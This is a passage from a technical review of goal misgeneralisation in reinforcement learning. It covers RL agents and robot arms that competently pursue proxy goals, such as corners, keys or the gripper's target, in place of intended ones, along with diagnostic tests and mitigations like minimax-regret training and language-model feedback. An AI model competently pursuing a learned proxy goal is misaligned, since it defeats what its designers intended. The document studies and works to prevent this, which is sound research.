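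Training on older experience offers some protection. DQN, a form of deep Q-learning that trains on stored transitions, handled the ice well when it kept the last 100,000 transitions but did worse when it kept only 10,000. Most hindsight-relabelling agents also train from a large store, which may make them less prone to the problem. However, these experiments did not include goal-conditioned agents.

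Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the icy maze, but it was not enough in a second task, where the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. During training the agent always started at the key's end, so being near the door meant it already had the key. When it started near the door instead, it behaved as if it had the key.

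## When a wrong target counts as goal misgeneralisation

An arm that moves its empty gripper smoothly to the target and an arm that twitches beside the block both leave the block where it was, but only the first seems to be pursuing a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) bases its definition of goal misgeneralisation on this difference and reports the first experiments to demonstrate the problem.

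By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent that learned to collect its training reward gets little of it in a changed environment, because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible in the new environment. A misspecified reward also leads to unintended behaviour, but that behaviour scores highly on the reward as specified.

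"Goal" here means whatever the behaviour is directed at, which need not be an input. None of the game-playing agents in these experiments received a goal as input. A goal-conditioned arm does receive one, the desired goal g, but its behaviour may be directed at something other than what g was meant to specify. The arm is meant to make m(s) equal m(g), where the goal map m returns the block's position. Its actual behaviour may fit a different map better, such as one that returns the gripper's position, in which case the arm still responds to every new g but to the wrong part of it.

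### Agents and devices

To make "appears to optimise" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. Either the policy is an agent that pursues some reward function R, or it is a device d, which turns observations into actions without optimising anything. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The weights η(R) and η(d) are the plausibility of each candidate before anyone sees the behaviour. The term p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. A common choice is to make it proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with more reward are more likely. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The goals that best fit the behaviour are then those with the largest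 product p(τ | R) η(R).

For example, suppose an agent takes 20 steps through a maze of 400 squares, all along the only shortest route to one particular square. If every square is equally plausible as a goal, the hypothesis that the agent is heading for that square has a prior weight of 1/400, but it predicts all 20 moves. An agent choosing among four directions at random would take the same path with probability 1/4²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

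Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories generated by rule rather than by trained agents. The possible goals were the accessible squares. Each device was a table that listed one action for each kind of cell that could lie ahead. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
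|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Follows a memorised path, moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The comparison works here, but the formula has no term for performance in training, which matters for the arm. An arm that never learned to push, but moves its gripper neatly to p*, gets low reward and looks like an agent. Only the accompanying assumptions that the policy earned high reward in training and has kept its capabilities rule out this case.

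### Coins, cheese and keys

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

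Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would bump into it by chance. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this estimate implied, so the coin still had some influence on them.

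Two maze experiments used different kinds of proxy. In one, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. It relied on location even when the cheese's position varied within a small region near the corner during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

The other maze tested colour against shape. The mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines.

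The keys-and-chests experiment is the closest to the gripper problem, because keys are useful only for opening chests. Each chest takes one key, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by grabbing every key it saw. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. An arm that places too much value on its gripper's position would be making a similar mistake.

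Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise action sequences. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but stops doing so later. These conditions are common and don't guarantee failure, because the agent also has to learn the proxy. This is more likely if the proxy is simpler to recognise than the intended goal or brings more frequent feedback.

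They also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agents, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "reach the wall". A goal-conditioned arm's value function could therefore respond correctly to the block even if its policy does not.

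### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows that, even though doing so brings negative reward.

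The agent can still navigate, and its training reward was correct. It uses the guide to decide where to go, much as a goal-conditioned arm uses the numbers in g. As long as the guide was right, following it and visiting the spheres in order were the same task.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the model must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation, in the sense that a small amount of tuning would get it to do the task. This rules out cases in which the agent pursues something simpler because it can't do the intended task.

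Odd behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the system competently pursues a wrong goal. In the discussion of *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a blog post about the same research, one of the researchers recalls testing whether a language model trained to summarise news would invent facts when summarising essays that contained no facts. It sometimes did, but overall its behaviour seemed strange rather than competently aimed at a wrong goal, and the researchers left the example out.

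### Four arms that leave the task undone

The definition can now be applied to four arms with different histories.

| What happened | Did the arm do the block task in training? | How does its behaviour score on its training reward now? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full-state reward favours parking the gripper, and the arm parks | no | well | misspecified reward |
| The arm never learned to move the block | no | poorly | incomplete learning |
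| The gripper's target always matched the block's, and the arm serves the gripper's when they differ | yes | poorly | goal misgeneralisation |
| The arm replays a memorised motion | yes | poorly | depends on how it responds to disturbances |

In the example of the gripper and block on a line, parking gave the best return of the three plans at a discount factor of 0.99, so an arm that parks there is doing what its bad reward favours. At 0.995, pushing the block all the way returned −480 and parking returned −805, so an arm that parks does poorly on its own reward as well as failing the task, probably because its learning is incomplete.

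A bad reward can also go unnoticed until conditions change. Suppose an arm trains on a full-state reward with the block already in its gripper, so moving to p* also delivers the block. When the block later starts across the table, the arm moves to p* without it and stays there. If this is still the best way to collect the full-state reward, the fault is in the reward, even though the behaviour looks like goal misgeneralisation. To distinguish the two, we need to score the new behaviour on the old reward.

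The arm may control its gripper very well, but it never learned to move the block, so a change of conditions can't explain its failure at the task.

For the arm with matching targets, suppose the goal lists both the gripper's target p* and the block's target b*, but the reward depends only on the block. In every training episode the gripper is supposed to finish at the block, so p* and b* are the same point, and the arm learns to bring the block there. When the arm is then asked to put the block on the right and the gripper on the left, it carries the block to the left. This meets both definitions, because the arm can still grasp, lift and place, its reward is low, and "bring the block to p*" describes what it does. The wrong target here would come from ordinary training, unlike the false goal that Bastankhah and colleagues planted in an agent's embeddings.

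A similar but less clear case is the arm that always trained with the block already between its fingers and later moves its empty gripper to the target. Langosco and colleagues' definition covers this case, because the arm did well in training and competently moves to a place that used to bring reward. It is doubtful whether the case meets Shah and colleagues' condition, because the arm might need a lot of further training to pick up a block at all.

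### Returning to a place or repeating a motion

Langosco and colleagues class memorised paths as capability failures, but their memorising policy moved at random whenever it was off its path. Their classification may therefore not apply to a robot arm that smoothly reaches for the place where the block used to be. The arm could be heading for that place, like the mouse that went to the corner, which would count as goal misgeneralisation. Or it could be repeating a fixed series of movements, in which case describing it as a device explains its behaviour at least as well as describing it as an agent with a goal.

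Moving the arm before it starts can show whether it is heading for a place or repeating a fixed series of movements. Suppose someone moves it 5 cm to the left. If it is heading for a place, it should correct for this and finish where it always did. If it is repeating the same relative movements, it will finish 5 cm too far left. This test doesn't work for an arm that replays a list of absolute positions, because that arm would also return to its usual path and finish in the usual place. For such an arm, an obstacle on that path is a better test, provided that the arm has learned to go round obstacles elsewhere.

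Such behaviour is common in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which receive camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The instruction serves as the goal. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested several VLAs on altered versions of a widely used set of simulated tasks. One instruction was to put the salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air in the usual place. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed its movements.

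Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised action sequences. Their examples fit this conclusion, but a policy that heads for a familiar place would also reach that place and grasp at air.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) further examined what determines where the arm goes. When the requested object and another object swapped positions, five VLAs closed their grippers almost exclusively at the requested object's old position. The arm could have gone there because the scene looked familiar or because the instruction named that object. To distinguish these explanations, the study changed the instruction to request a different object. Some models still went to nearly the same place. Models from the π family went to the newly requested object's training position, so their destination depended on the goal they received but not on where the object was.

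*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar pattern and describes it as the instruction selecting which trajectory the policy replays. It also finds that a policy can respond to language and track objects visually and still choose the wrong action. A policy that fails to reach a moved object may therefore still be able to see it.

These models learned mainly by copying demonstrations, so "low reward" has to mean failure at the intended task. The same question applies to the robots that failed at a new table height when they used proprioception, because an arm that returns to its old height could be pursuing a position or repeating a movement.

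### Changing one part of the goal at a time

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that leads to similar optimal behaviour to the intended goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. It calls situations that separate the two goals "proxy-distinguishing". For an arm that trained with p* = b*, any goal in which the two targets differ is proxy-distinguishing, so this case can be tested directly by giving the arm such a goal.

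Suppose the block starts at +5 cm on a line and the arm has trained with matching targets. The researcher changes one target at a time and keeps everything else fixed. The table shows where the block would finish, in centimetres, under different policies.

| Policy | Both targets at +20 | Only the gripper's target changed to −20 | Only the block's target changed to −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the block's target | +20 | +20 | −20 |
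| Follows the gripper's target | +20 | −20 | +20 |
| Averages the two | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats one memorised motion | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Never moves the block | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Four of these policies have the same result in the first column, the only column that an ordinary evaluation would cover. By testing more values of each target, the researcher could calculate how far the block's final position moves per centimetre of change in p* and in b*. The intended policy would score 0 for p* and 1 for b*.

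The researcher should also record the path, the grip and the gripper's final position. Mismatched targets are new to the network, so the arm may move incoherently, and a single block could land near p* by accident. The proxy explanation is convincing only if the arm places the block cleanly at p* for many different values of p*. The researcher also needs several training runs, because p* and b* are identical in training, and which one the network uses may depend on its random initial weights.

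The combinations must also be physically possible. If b* is in mid-air and p* is on the far side of the table, the arm can't hold the block at b* and also finish at p*. Putting b* on the table avoids this problem.

No one seems to have published results of this test on a goal-conditioned arm whose gripper and block targets matched in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* comes closest because it separates the requested object from its usual place. However, its goals are sentences, and the wrong cue is a remembered location rather than another part of the goal.

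Existing benchmarks provide useful parts of the design. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 robot policies on 8,000 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair have the same starting state, instruction, random seed and actions until the gripper nears the object. Then one thing changes in one of the two, such as the target's position or the camera angle. The changes lowered the policies' success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The pairing removes most of the chance variation between runs, and the same method would suit a change of p* or b*. But *LIBERO-MAX* scores only success, so an arm that goes to the target's old position gets the same score as one that reaches the new position and drops the object.

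Tests that change only the instruction have had mixed results. In *InstructMove* (2026), the policy followed the goal input, reaching the requested object at a rate of 0.72 when the instruction named a different visible object, compared with 0.74 under the original instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), grasps under a changed instruction were spread between the newly requested object and the one from the training task. A real arm might therefore fall between the pure policies in the table.

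### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

A sceptic could object that every failure counts as the competent pursuit of some goal, because any behaviour maximises some reward function. For example, a reward function could give one point for exactly the movements the arm made. Even if we consider only sensible goals, several usually fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agents' goal could have been to move right, to reach the end wall or to go where coins usually are.

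Comparing agents with devices answers part of this. A reward tailored to one trajectory should have a tiny weight η(R), so it adds almost nothing to p_agt. But someone has to choose the weights, and Langosco and colleagues admit that useful ones are generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. In practice, researchers judge by eye whether behaviour looks goal-directed.

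A better reply is that different goals predict different behaviour in some situations. The permeable wall distinguished "move right" from "reach the wall", which no ordinary level could have done. Some remaining ambiguity is harmless, such as whether a goal is worth one point or two. A goal is a useful description of an agent to the extent that it predicts what the agent will do in situations other than those used to infer the goal.

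Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then giving each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recording which one it reached first. They gave each object a score, with the probability of choosing A over B depending only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the rest, compared with about 50% for guessing. A short list of preferences therefore summarised the agents' behaviour well, even though training had never required them to choose between such pairs.

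People can still mislabel those preferences. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the choice between the yellow gem and the red line with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They first found that the original test was flawed because shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. After correcting this, they found that most agents still preferred the gem, which seems to confirm that the agents were pursuing yellow things.

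But when the red line became a green one, many agents preferred the line. Agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green channel would go for a green line, while one that used the red channel would not. Given a choice between red and green lines on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, although their training had differed only in the random seed. Their apparent preference for a colour, or sometimes for a shape, was largely a preference for whatever showed up in one channel.

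Colour preference only partly explains the agents' behaviour. Their choices between red and green lines explained only 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have responded to shape as well. Brown and Young also found that shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the original result.

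If the block lands at p* for dozens of different goals, the modest prediction that the arm follows p* is well supported. We would need further tests, such as swapping the order of the entries in the goal vector, to tell whether the network represents p* as a place for the gripper or just uses the first two numbers in the vector.

### Planners that pursue impossible states

An agent can also pursue a wrong target that it generated itself. Some planning agents use a learned model to propose intermediate states, then try to reach them one after another. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those states are impossible.

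In one grid game, the agent needs both a sword and a shield to defeat a monster, and can't drop either after picking it up. Some proposed target states can never occur, such as one without the agent in it. Others can occur in the game but can't be reached from the agent's current state, such as one in which the agent doesn't have the sword after it has already picked it up. In a test with a planner called Skipper, about 3% of the proposed targets could never occur and about 5% couldn't be reached from the agent's current state.

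These rates are low, but plans often contain several targets. If each of five targets had an independent 8% chance of being impossible, about a third of plans would include at least one impossible target. A planner may also favour impossible targets if it overestimates their value, for example because a route through them looks like a shortcut.

Ordinary hindsight relabelling contributes to the problem, because it gives the agent no practice at recognising goals it can't reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues therefore added an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target. Half of the evaluator's training targets come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the planner's proposals. The estimate for an unreachable target keeps rising during training, so the planner can reject that target.

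With the evaluator, Skipper chose impossible targets much less often and did better on new versions of the game, averaged over 20 runs. A second planner, LEAP, improved in the same way in another environment. LEAP is more vulnerable to impossible targets than Skipper because it commits to a whole sequence of targets, and a single impossible one can ruin the sequence.

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues class goal misgeneralisation as a form of delusional behaviour, since the agent competently pursues a problematic target. The agent–device comparison might not distinguish it from other forms, because a planner that walks steadily towards an unreachable square also gets low reward and looks like an agent. But the planner's final goal is still to defeat the monster, and it goes the wrong way because it misjudges what is possible. Rejecting the impossible target is enough to correct its behaviour.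 This would not help an arm that carries the block to the gripper's target, because that target is reachable.

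## How training conditions change which goal is learned

Training penalises an agent for pursuing a proxy only when the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. Suppose an arm always carries the block to the gripper's target, which differs from the block's target in 1% of training episodes. If the reward is 1 for delivering the block to its own target, this arm earns an average of 0.99 per episode, compared with 1 for an arm that does the intended task. In general, if the two goals require different behaviour in a fraction p of episodes, and an agent pursuing the proxy earns L less reward in each of those episodes, its average return is lower by pL.

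A gap of 0.01 is easy to overlook. A test of 100 such episodes has a 37% chance of including none in which the targets differ. Training rarely reaches the exact maximum and may well stop at 0.99. Yet whenever the targets differ, the arm that follows the gripper's target loses all the reward it could have earned. If following the proxy causes only a short detour, so that L is 0.1, the gap is 0.001.

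A designer can show the agent situations where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour more often, or give those situations more weight in training. Langosco and colleagues made them more frequent by moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels, but they already knew which proxy they wanted to rule out.

### Training against the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to find separating situations without knowing the proxy. It relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level (one particular layout of the environment) and the return the policy gets there:

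G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The arm that follows the gripper's target has an average regret of 0.01 but a worst-case regret of 1. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax-regret training minimises worst-case regret.

The paper proves a theorem about each objective, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose ordinary training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the share p of separating levels is at most ε, at least one of these policies will pursue the proxy after deployment and do badly. This follows from the arithmetic above, because the policy loses at most 1 in each separating level and therefore at most ε on average. With ε and p both at 0.01, training could return the arm that follows the gripper's target. If the targets differed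 in 90% of episodes after deployment, its average return would be 0.1. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

The second theorem guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of the best on every mix of levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle be optimal in all of them, which makes the smallest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy with a worst-case regret of 0.01 loses at most 0.01 in any level, and therefore at most 0.01 on average over any mix.

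The guarantee weakens when the agent can't observe the full state. If the block is in one of two closed boxes and the arm has time to open only one, no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. Removing a regret of 0.5 elsewhere, such as in episodes where the targets differ, therefore doesn't improve the objective.

Maximising worst-case return would not work as a substitute for minimising regret, because the worst levels are often impossible. In maze experiments with this objective, under most settings about 80% of the stored training levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels drawn at random. The agents didn't learn to solve even the ordinary levels. Minimising regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a best possible return of 0, and so a regret of 0.

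### Mazes with rare separating levels

No training method minimises worst-case regret exactly. The usual approximation is a form of unsupervised environment design, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes as a game between a student and a teacher. The teacher generates levels, looking for ones where the student has high regret, and the student trains on them.

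The minimax-regret researchers compared three ways of choosing levels. Domain randomisation, the ordinary method, draws them at random from a fixed mix. Prioritised level replay also draws levels at random, but stores up to 4,096 with high estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments, an edit could vary a separating level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

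The agent was a mouse in a grid maze. The researchers tested shares of separating levels in the underlying mix from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%.

| Intended goal | Proxy | Separating levels | Share needed with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | Cheese placed anywhere in the maze | about 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
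| Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy effectively on levels that separated it from the intended goal. They had therefore learned a wrong goal, rather than merely becoming less competent.

Regret-based training usually needed far fewer separating levels. In the corner task, every version worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. ACCEL with exact regret values worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested, including one level in 100,000. At that share, the published settings for the two cheese tasks imply that the agent met roughly 1.5 million new levels, of which only about 15 separated the goals. ACCEL could store these and fill its collection with variants of them.

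Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish task, domain randomisation gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1%, but this took more than 200 million steps. At lower shares, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based versions did after 200 million. However, regret-based training took about twice as long to run for the same number of steps, because it also had to test levels before choosing them.

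The dish task also shows that the required share of separating levels depends on how the observations present the two goals. When the agent received the dish's position and the cheese's position once each, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even with few separating levels. Giving it the dish's position six times and the cheese's once made domain randomisation much more likely to fail, but had little effect on regret-based training. An arm that receives its gripper's target in several forms might need more episodes in which the block's target differs from the gripper's.

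### When the regret estimate is wrong

The exact regret values came from an algorithm that solved every maze, which is rarely possible outside small grids. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. An agent that always pursues the proxy may never achieve a high return in a level that separates the proxy from the intended goal, so its estimated regret there can be low when its true regret is high.

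This seems to have happened in the keys-and-chests task. With only three chests in a separating level, the agent rarely got a high return by luck, and ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. An arm that always carries the block to the gripper's target could cause the same problem. Unless it sometimes delivers the block to b* by accident, its best return and its estimated regret are both 0 on episodes where the two targets differ.

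Better estimates require more training. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how PAIRED trains a second policy for comparison and FARR trains a near-optimal policy for each level it evaluates. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that poor estimates can also waste training on levels where the agent fails through bad luck.

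A newer alternative to regret is learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. It does not require knowing the best possible return, but it may suit this problem badly. If an arm fails every time the targets differ, learnability would rate those episodes as too hard to be worth practising. The minimax-regret experiments did not test learnability.

Regret-based training doesn't require the designer to name the proxy, but it does require a level generator that can produce separating levels, where the proxy and the intended goal differ. If the ordinary mix contains no such levels and the edits can't create any, the method has none to find. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese, it worked even with no separating levels in the original mix. For an arm, the simulator would have to allow p* and b* to differ.

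The reward must also be correct in those levels. In the example of the gripper and block on a line, parking was optimal under the full-state distance reward at a discount factor of 0.99. A gripper that parks therefore has zero regret, and minimax-regret training would not change its behaviour.

If no separating situation is available before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this on CoinRun agents with a supervisor they could consult. Help consistently improved performance, but agents that decided when to ask on the basis of their internal state did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. An agent can't notice that the coin is in an unusual place if it has discarded the coin's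 position. (Langosco and colleagues found that the coin still had a slight influence on their agents, so this may vary between agents.)

### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's goal can also depend on training before the current task. Brown and Young trained 12 of their 108 maze agents to find a single coloured shape. The other 96 had a second stage of training with another goal object, which sometimes shared a colour, a shape or both with the first. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

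Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much the agent learned to prefer the new one. For example, after training on a red diamond, training on a red cross strengthened the preference for red but increased the preference for crosses much less than training on the red cross alone did.

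Brown and Young explain this with a model that gives each colour and shape a weight. An object's value is the sum of its features' weights, and training on an object raises those weights until its value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, all weights start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
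| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the red cross has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because the agent has already learned to value red. Training adds only the missing 0.5, split equally between the weights for red and cross. The diamond's weight stays at 0.5 because nothing in the second stage penalises it.

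The full model lets features differ in strength and affect one another. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents generally preferred shape to colour, but an agent trained only on a red diamond, for example, preferred red objects to diamonds.

The model used 57 fitted parameters to describe 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When an agent clearly preferred one object in a pair, the model predicted which one correctly 88% of the time. A version that considered only the last training stage was correct 77% of the time, and one that included both stages but ignored their order was correct 87% of the time. Earlier training therefore mattered a lot for these agents, but the order of the stages mattered much less. The model's accuracy on pairs fell to 79% when Brown and Young excluded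 episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

The model also shows how an unrewarded object can separate two possible goals. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains a red plus. The agent currently reaches the cross 50% of the time, the plus 40% of the time and neither 10% of the time. With equally strong features, the model changes the weights in these proportions:

- cross: 1 − 0.5 = +0.5
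- plus: −0.4
- red: 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1

Because the maze also contains a red plus, an agent that follows the rule "go to red things" will sometimes go to the plus instead of the red cross. Training therefore mostly reinforces going to the cross's shape rather than its colour. Without the plus, it would reinforce both equally.

An arm that first learns to reach a gripper target, then practises moving blocks with p* and b* always equal, resembles the agent that learned red first. It might keep using p* as its destination and learn little about b*. But Brown and Young tested only one kind of network and one learning algorithm, on mazes, with one random seed per training sequence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could change which colour an agent preferred, so predictions for a single agent may not hold. To use the model, the designer must also know which features matter and have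 trained enough similar agents to estimate their weights.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model may contain the information that a mouse should look for cheese rather than corners, even if the agent's training data doesn't distinguish between the two goals. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to provide this information to an agent in Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze, again keeping the cheese in or near the upper right corner during training.

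Nait El Barj and Sautory trained the agent with the ordinary reward for 50 million steps, then showed GPT-4 300 recorded attempts and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, without training it there, and had GPT-4 choose the better attempt in each of 1,800 pairs. They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour. The agent finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the ordinary reward.

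The method increased test reward for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. Even a perfect judge could not have helped there, because going to the cheese and going to the corner were the same behaviour in every training maze. For larger regions, the agent already learned to find the cheese fairly well from the ordinary reward.

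GPT-4 solved only 10% of mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half the paths in the judging test succeeded. A more capable model should make fewer errors of this kind.

Nait El Barj and Sautory also had to do some of the work that their method is meant to automate. In one published answer, GPT-4 listed eight possible weaknesses, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheese. They acted only on the suggestion about the cheese's location, which they knew to be the problem. They could also create the mazes that separated the goals. Training directly in those mazes would be simpler if the ordinary reward were available there, but they designed the method for cases where that reward is unavailable.

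Later work made such labels easier to produce. *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning of Generalizable Language-Conditioned Policies with Low-fidelity Data* (2024) used a language model to label whether states met a written goal, then trained small networks to reproduce the labels. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the networks' labels matched the true reward almost 100% of the time. Such labels are useful for agents with many goals, but the paper did not test whether they prevent goal misgeneralisation.

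### Telling a reward model what to ignore

A language model can also identify the relevant parts of the state before the agent acts. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies this idea to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. In the paper, a robot arm carries a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration that curves away from the laptop and towards the person doesn't show which of the two the demonstrator cared about, but an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" does.

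The state had 19 numbers describing the end-effector and its surroundings. GPT-4o read the instruction and produced a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 for each relevant number and 0 for the rest. Unlike the goal masks that Eppe and colleagues used, this mask applies to a learned reward function. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations:

λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

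The penalty grows when adding noise to a task-irrelevant state dimension changes the learned reward. The noise supplies cases the demonstrations lack, in which relevant and irrelevant dimensions vary separately. For example, if the gripper and block always finish together in a robot arm's demonstrations, adding noise only to the gripper's position creates states in which they are apart. The penalty then trains the reward function to give these states the same reward as the originals.

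In simulation, a method that received the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the method with masks. On a real robot arm, Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories. Compared with using no masks, GPT-4o's masks lowered the regret of the chosen trajectories by 44.8%, and correct masks lowered it by 59.4%. The difference gives a rough idea of how much mask errors increased regret.

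A mask that keeps an irrelevant state dimension may let a misleading correlation survive, and one that removes a relevant dimension may make the reward function leave out something the person cares about. Hwang and colleagues measured both errors on simple preferences that each involved one object.

| Instruction | Share of kept numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the mask kept |
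|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous, such as "stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

To clarify an instruction, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and inferred which object the person meant. Its answers included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Clarifying instructions mainly helped the masks leave out irrelevant state dimensions.

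The harm from masking a relevant number depends on how the method applies the mask. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the masked numbers to zero. This worked well with correct masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Once the laptop's position is set to zero, the agent can't learn that it matters, however many demonstrations it sees. With the penalty, the number remains available to the agent, so enough demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken mask if λ is not too large.

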